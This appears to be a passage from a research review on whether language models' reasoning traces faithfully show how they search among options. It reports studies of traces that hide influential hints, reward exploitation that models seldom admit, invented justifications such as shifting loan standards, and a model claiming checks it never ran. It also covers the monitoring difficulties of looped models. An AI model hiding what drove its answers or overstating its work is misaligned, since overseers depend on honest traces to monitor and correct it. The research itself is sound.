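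The model backtracked in 32 percent of cases, meaning one option led for at least three passes before another overtook it and became the final answer. In 72 percent of these switches, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25 percent, but every abandoned option was wrong, so one in three is a fairer benchmark. The new answer was correct about half the time.

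This is good evidence that a model's provisional answer can change without the model writing any text, but it is weaker evidence of search in Simon's sense. The probabilities don't show that the model examined the options one at a time, and an even spread could mean that it was weighing all four or had not yet weighed any. The model also didn't decide when to stop, because the researchers always ran 30 passes. The evidence comes from a single small model.

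#### How much frontier models can do without writing

The question became more pressing in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped design and that part of its reasoning therefore does not appear in language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that such reports were causing undue alarm, but OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

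Researchers measure what a model can do without writing out its reasoning by its time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using mathematics tasks alone.

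Subramani asked Astra and Sol questions that require several facts in sequence, told them to answer immediately, and checked that they had used no reasoning tokens. In one series, the models had to start from a capital city, recall the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Each version of the question identified the city less directly than the one before.

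| How the question identified the city | Astra correct | Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As above, with the river described as the longest through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As above, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, as expected if the model has to work through the steps internally. Astra was at least as accurate as Sol on all 24 of Subramani's questions.

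Subramani suspects that looping helps because it gives the model several chances to retrieve facts and lets it pass on more information than a single written token can hold. But Astra's computation is reportedly at most twice as deep as GPT-4's, so depth alone is unlikely to explain its shorter traces. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka argues instead that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so has less to write down and correct. If so, a short trace could still be a fairly complete record of the model's reasoning.

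Whichever explanation is right, if each option were a short sum, a model that can follow a chain of four or five facts without writing could probably work out all five options before writing its first line. Experimenters should therefore first check that the model cannot rank the options when it has to answer immediately. Options that passed this check for Sol may not pass it for Astra.

### Comparing repeated runs of an agent

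Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for early commitment without predicting any particular answer. They had an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B look up information to answer 100 questions, ten times each. They measured how similar the agent's activations at the fourth step were across the ten runs of each question. If the runs have settled on the same approach, the activations should be alike, and the runs should vary less from then on.

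As expected, the number of steps varied less when activations were more similar across runs, but the correlation was modest (−0.35). It was −0.65 for a Qwen model. Much of the link arises because runs that retrieve the same documents have similar activations and go on to behave similarly. The similarity of the retrieved text was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.63, and the link with activations disappeared once Mehta and Datta controlled for text similarity. The link with activations was also absent on hard questions.

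The measure didn't distinguish good commitments from bad ones either. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 for questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer. Telling the agent to commit to a strategy made its behaviour 28 percent less variable than a neutral instruction of the same length did, but its answers were no more accurate.

The method's main drawback for studying stopping is that it compares runs, so it cannot show when a single run stopped considering alternatives. Ten agents that all open the first three products in a shop would look highly committed from the start, even if each was still undecided after the third.

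### Training models to stop writing after they decide

Parekh and Goyal used a probe to reduce performative text during training. They forced answers throughout a set of traces, marked everything after the first correct forced answer as performative, and trained the probe to recognise this text. During reinforcement learning, a correct solution received no reward if the probe classified too much of it as performative.

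A model under this kind of pressure might learn to change its activations without changing its writing. Parekh and Goyal guarded against this by applying the probe to a fixed copy of the original model as it processed the same text. The model in training could then affect the score only by changing what it wrote.

On programming problems, the share of traces that the probe flagged fell from 26.7 to 7.6 percent. A separate language model that never saw the probe's scores judged 73 percent of traces faithful after this training, compared with 49 percent after ordinary training. Penalising only length made traces shorter but raised the flagged share to 37.4 percent, so shortening traces was not enough to remove the performative part. The final model solved 18.3 percent of test problems, compared with 21.4 percent after ordinary training. Parekh and Goyal ran each kind of training only once.

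On MMLU-Redux, the probe flagged only 1.6 percent of traces even after ordinary training, whereas Boppana and colleagues had found large amounts of performative reasoning on the same questions. The two studies used different models, and smaller models seem to be less performative, but the two measures may also capture different things.

To study satisficing, the method would have to date the model's commitment to the last time its forced answer changes, not to the first correct forced answer. Even then, the training could alter the behaviour under study. A model that provisionally chose B and then evaluated C would lose its reward for continuing, so it might learn to take the first good-enough option.

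## Considerations the written reasoning omits or invents

A model's reasoning trace can omit a reason that affected its choice or include one that didn't. Either error would distort a record of the model's search based on the trace, however carefully researchers coded the text. Researchers cannot list everything that influences a model's answer, so they usually add one known influence, a hint, and check whether the model mentions it.

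### Planted hints

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they either attributed an answer to a supposed expert or gave the models example questions whose answers followed a pattern. These hints changed the models' answers, but the written explanations didn't mention the hints.

Yanda Chen and colleagues then tested reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Traces without this acknowledgment tended to be longer than traces with it, so the models probably weren't omitting it for lack of space. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

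Young ran a larger version with 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered every question without a hint, then again with each of six hints, five of which were pieces of text. All six hints pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. A hint counted as influencing the model if the model switched to that answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace showed the model relying on the hint.

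| Hint | Content | Share of influenced traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags in the prompt list this answer as the key | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | This answer comes from unauthorized access to the key | 79.4% |

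The models acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of 10,276 cases, or 69.7 percent. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with a model's size.

The rates depend heavily on the method. A second way of judging the same traces gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent and raised the rate for the professor's opinion from 53.9 to 97.3 percent. DeepSeek-R1's rate in Young's study was 74.8 percent, nearly twice its rate in the earlier study, perhaps because Young's hints were blunter and the judge was more lenient. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance, in which case there was no influence to disclose. Even so, both studies found many traces that omitted a hint the model had apparently followed.

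The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. It is the hint closest to a change in search order, and it influenced only 186 of 5,976 runs, about 3 percent. Young left it out of the comparison because it added no text for a judge to look for. A study of search has the same difficulty, since a model that takes an option because it came first is unlikely to write that down.

Models mentioned hints much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning traces. A rough keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 percent of the traces but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A researcher who coded only the final answers would therefore miss most of these influences.

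Suppose the prompt with the five options (A = 6, B = 11, C = 9, D = 14, E = 7) adds that most people choose B. The model evaluates A and B, writes that B is good enough, and takes it. Someone coding the trace would infer a satisficer with a reservation level above 6 and at most 11. But if the model chose B because of the remark, its stated reason for stopping did not affect the choice. Moving D to the top of the list would help distinguish these explanations, because a satisficer with that reservation level would then take D, while a model following the remark would still take B.

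### Influences that nobody planted

Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025). They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. They then collected ten answers to each question from each of 15 models.

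When asked whether India's Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In one trace it reasoned correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have answered yes, but it answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. This time it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

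Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one question than on the other and its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5 percent of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04 percent (two pairs). These rates are far lower than those in the hint experiments, but this test is much harder to fail because it detects a hidden influence only when the model contradicts itself. The researchers estimate that about 2 percent of the data is still ambiguous, so the lowest rates may not mean much.

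In 18 percent of flagged pairs for the median model, the model cited the same facts but argued differently, which cannot be explained by rewording the question changing which facts the model recalls. That simpler explanation could account for about half of the flagged pairs, in which only the facts changed, for instance when a model gave the same film two different release dates. The researchers suspect that models pick facts to suit an answer in these pairs too, but the evidence is weaker.

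The value a model writes for an option in its trace may be a consequence of its choice. If the model already favours option B and so writes too low a value for option D, a researcher classifying the trace will record a maximizer that miscalculated D, even though the model had decided before it wrote that value.

Stated standards can shift in the same way. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, lending and university admissions. A language model proposed factors that might matter, such as religion or fluency in Spanish, and wrote versions of each application with and without them. The researchers flagged a factor if it significantly shifted decisions and the tested model cited it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

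Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than for others, and cited religion in 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision flipped. In two applications with identical finances, it described the debt-to-income ratio as an overwhelming problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A reservation level estimated from these two traces would reflect a standard that the model had apparently adjusted to fit its decision. Effects like that of religion were small, though, and the 95 percent confidence interval included zero for a third of the flagged factors.

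Models also overstate how much they have searched. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues gave six models problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. One problem was to find the positive whole numbers $n$ for which $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for $n = 1$ and tried one set of numbers for $n = 2$, which failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any larger $n$. The answer is right, but the trace contains no such examination, and in a separate conversation the same model judged the step invalid. A claim like this would make an agent that stopped early appear to have searched thoroughly.

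### Steps that look important

Even without a hidden influence, readers may not be able to tell which written steps affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* measures a step's importance by resampling. Let $V(s)$ be the share of continuations from the text $s$ that reach the trace's original answer, and $Q(s,a)$ the share after the model adds step $a$. The importance of the step, which the paper calls its advantage, is

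$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

In one trace on a geometry problem, the model wrote two similar-looking remarks that it might have made a mistake. The first was about the problem setup, and the chance of reaching the model's eventual answer didn't change. The second was about the coordinates of a point. The model then found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52 to 94 percent.

The researchers sampled 50 continuations at every step and called a step consequential if it clearly changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. On mathematics problems, only 1.8 percent of the steps Qwen3-1.7B wrote in its ordinary mode were consequential. The researchers then asked other language models to find these steps by reading the trace, and scored them on a scale where picking steps at random gives about 0.02. Random variation in the resampling kept the highest achievable score well below 1,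 but the best of these models still reached only about a ninth of that maximum. Models trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30 on traces that ended in a wrong answer, about half of what was achievable. On traces that ended in the right answer, they scored at most 0.10, where 0.51 to 0.64 was achievable.

The judges were language models, so this doesn't directly measure how well people would do. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, two human experts labelled more than 1,000 traces and agreed closely on which were unfaithful, with kappas between 0.81 and 0.97. The most common faults they recorded were skipped steps and selective explanations. But they saw only the text, not a record of the model's computation, so their agreement doesn't show that they identified what caused the answers.

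A model can also use a step that has low importance, because the measure identifies only steps that changed the answer the model was heading toward. The earlier satisficer's continuations all end in B, so each step has an importance of zero, but the model may still have needed to write out the sum for B to compute its value.

The researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B, in its thinking mode, 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most readers thought the author was in the wrong, then gave it the same accounts with a cue that the author was not in the wrong. Adding the cue reduced the share of traces with at least one consequential step from 58 to 15 percent. The cue apparently determined most answers before the reasoning began, so even steps that mentioned it made little difference.

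*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) tested the causal effect of individual steps and similarly found that steps with a minimal effect on the answer, which it calls "decorative", are interleaved with steps that matter. Performative reasoning after a commitment point is different because a researcher could remove it by cutting the trace there. The method is approximate, and the evidence comes mainly from mathematics. If the same happens when models choose among options, a model might write "C comes to 9, which is worse than B" without weighing C, and then actually evaluate D.

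### Models trained to write out a search

Researchers can study search traces more precisely by training a model on the steps of a known algorithm. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues did this in *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) with Countdown, which resembles the Game of 24 but has a different target each time. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example in which a depth-first search must make 10 from 2, 3 and 5. It first multiplies 2 by 5, leaving 3 and 10, which give 13 or 7. It then backs up and multiplies 2 by 3, leaving 5 and 6, which give 11 or 1. It then adds 2 and 3 and reaches 10 with 5 + 5. The written trace contains all three attempts, including the two that failed.

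The record is still incomplete. Multiplying 3 by 10 was also possible after the first step, but it doesn't appear, presumably because the algorithm discards results too far from the target. Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left such discarding out of the text, along with the rule of thumb that decides which operation to try next. A reader can therefore see the order of the attempts, but not the reason for that order or which options the search discarded.

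A small model trained from scratch on 500,000 searches by 12 different procedures solved 51 percent of new problems, compared with 26 percent for a model trained only on correct solutions with no dead ends. Its searches didn't closely follow any of the 12 procedures. The best match shared 57 percent of the intermediate states on average, and the worst shared 27 percent. This measure ignores the order of the states, so the match in order could have been worse.

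In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mazes with traces from A\*, a search algorithm that keeps a list of cells it could examine next and always takes the one with the lowest estimated total path length. To check whether the models' own traces followed the algorithm's rules, they used a program that replayed each trace and rejected it if it contained an illegal step, such as examining a wall or a cell that the trace had not yet listed as reachable.

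On mazes of the type it had trained on, one model found a correct path 79.9 percent of the time, and 97.7 percent of the traces behind those paths were valid. Validity fell on harder mazes. In a smaller training run, only 51.8 percent of the traces behind correct paths were valid on the hardest set. A single error invalidates the whole trace, and these mazes need roughly 800 operations, so one error in every 1,200 operations would invalidate about half the traces.

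Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on shuffled traces, so that each maze came with a search of some other maze. The model wrote no valid traces but found a correct path 83.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than a model trained on the right traces. A model trained without traces found a correct path 10 percent of the time. Writing something in the form of a search evidently helped, even though the text described a search of a different maze.

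Further training with reinforcement learning didn't reliably make the traces more accurate. For models trained on cave-like mazes, it raised the share of correct paths from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, while the share of valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. On the other type of maze, the share of valid traces rose by about one percentage point.

Comparing a trace with A\* shows whether the text follows the algorithm, but the model's own search could differ from both. The program also seems to miss some errors in search order. Its list of errors doesn't include examining a cell while another cell waiting to be examined has a lower estimate, so a trace could examine cells in a different order from A\* and still pass. The models are small and the shuffled traces are an extreme case, but the experiment shows that a correct answer can follow a well-formed, false account of a search. A correct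 answer alone therefore doesn't establish that the trace before it is accurate.

### What an omission leaves intact

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments wrongly treat incomplete traces as unfaithful. A trace compresses a large computation into a few sentences and has to leave things out, so a trace that doesn't mention a hint may still include steps that are true and affected the answer.

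Part of their evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let $p(x,c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer when the model has question $x$ and trace $c$. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint, and $c_h$ a trace the model wrote after seeing the hint but without mentioning it. The two effects, averaged over questions, are

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

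The researchers measured the indirect effect by removing the hint from the question but keeping the trace the model had written after seeing it. If that trace raises the probability of the hinted answer from 0.1 to 0.6, it carries much of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint. In three small models, a professor's opinion had an indirect effect significantly above zero on all three sets of questions, and it was often about as large as the direct effect.

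The distinction also matters for search. A remark that most people choose B might lead a model to evaluate only A and B, then pick B because of what it has written. The trace would accurately show which options the model evaluated and omit only why it ignored the others.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question. For one model, the probability that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor was close to 0.9, which they interpret as a sign that single traces are merely incomplete. But mentions could still be rare in individual traces. If each trace independently had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would include at least one mention 89 percent of the time. The other two models stayed below 0.5, and more samples barely raised the probability of a mention when the hint was a tag or a visual mark. The language model used to detect mentions was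 also unreliable, finding only 31 percent of those that people had identified.

A different defence is that explanations help observers predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, showed a second model one decision and asked it to predict the first model's decision on a similar case, with and without the first model's explanation. They measured the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed:

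$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

An improvement from 70 to 76 percent accuracy, for example, counts as a gain of 20 percent because it removes a fifth of the errors. The gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent across 18 models, and Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion with reasoning traces in place of explanations. But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle of not intervening, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

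The benefit may be limited to simple decisions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from two Qwen models did not help predict unusual behaviour or mistakes on open-ended prompts. The cases in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* were mostly yes-or-no judgements from tables of facts, such as whether a patient has heart disease.

How well an explanation predicts choices is a poor test of whether it describes the search accurately, because a satisficer can make exactly the same choices as a maximizer. Suppose the satisficer who reads from the top with a reservation level of 10 said it had compared all the options and liked B best, then D, C, E and A. That explanation would correctly predict its choice from every menu, even though the satisficer never made that comparison.

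### Errors that would mislead a test of satisficing

Each of these findings corresponds to an error a trace could introduce into a search record. The table applies each one to the five options, and the model chooses B in every case.

| Error in the trace | Actual search | Written search | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits an option it examined | A to E, taking D for 4 | A, B | A full search looks like satisficing |
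| Lists an option it never weighed | A, B | A, B, C | Satisficing looks like a longer search |
| Gives a false order | B, A, C | A, C, B | Looking at three options looks like satisficing |
| Gives a false reason for stopping | A, B, because it always looks at two | A, B, because B is over 10 | A fixed quota looks like a reservation level |

A trace would be most misleading if it left out options the model examined after finding the one it eventually chose, because those options are the main evidence against satisficing. Without them, the chosen option appears to be the last one examined, as satisficing predicts, and nothing in the text suggests that anything is missing. None of the studies above counted such omissions, so nobody knows how common they are.

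Occasional omissions would matter much less than a habit of leaving out rejected options. Suppose a model examines five options, A to E, chooses B, and independently omits each rejected option half the time. Only one trace in eight would omit all three options after B, so most traces would still show that the model searched past B. If it always omitted those three, it would look like a satisficer in every trace.

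A false order is nearly as serious when a model rearranges its account so that the chosen option comes last, which can make it look like a satisficer. A false order can also hide satisficing, since a satisficer that examined C and then B would fail the test if it wrote about B first. Options that the model lists without weighing mostly make satisficers look like something else, so they are less likely to produce a false finding of satisficing. They can still distort an estimate of the reservation level. If the model never weighed A, rejecting A is no evidence that its level is above 6.

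A false stopping reason is the easiest to guard against, because a researcher can infer the stopping rule from how the model's choices change across menus. Detecting omitted options requires an experiment more like the hint studies. The researcher could raise D from 14 to 40 while keeping the sum equally hard and everything else the same. A satisficer that reads from the top and stops at B never reaches D, so it should still choose B. If the model often switches to D, it was probably examining D in the original menu too, even if its traces there stopped at B.
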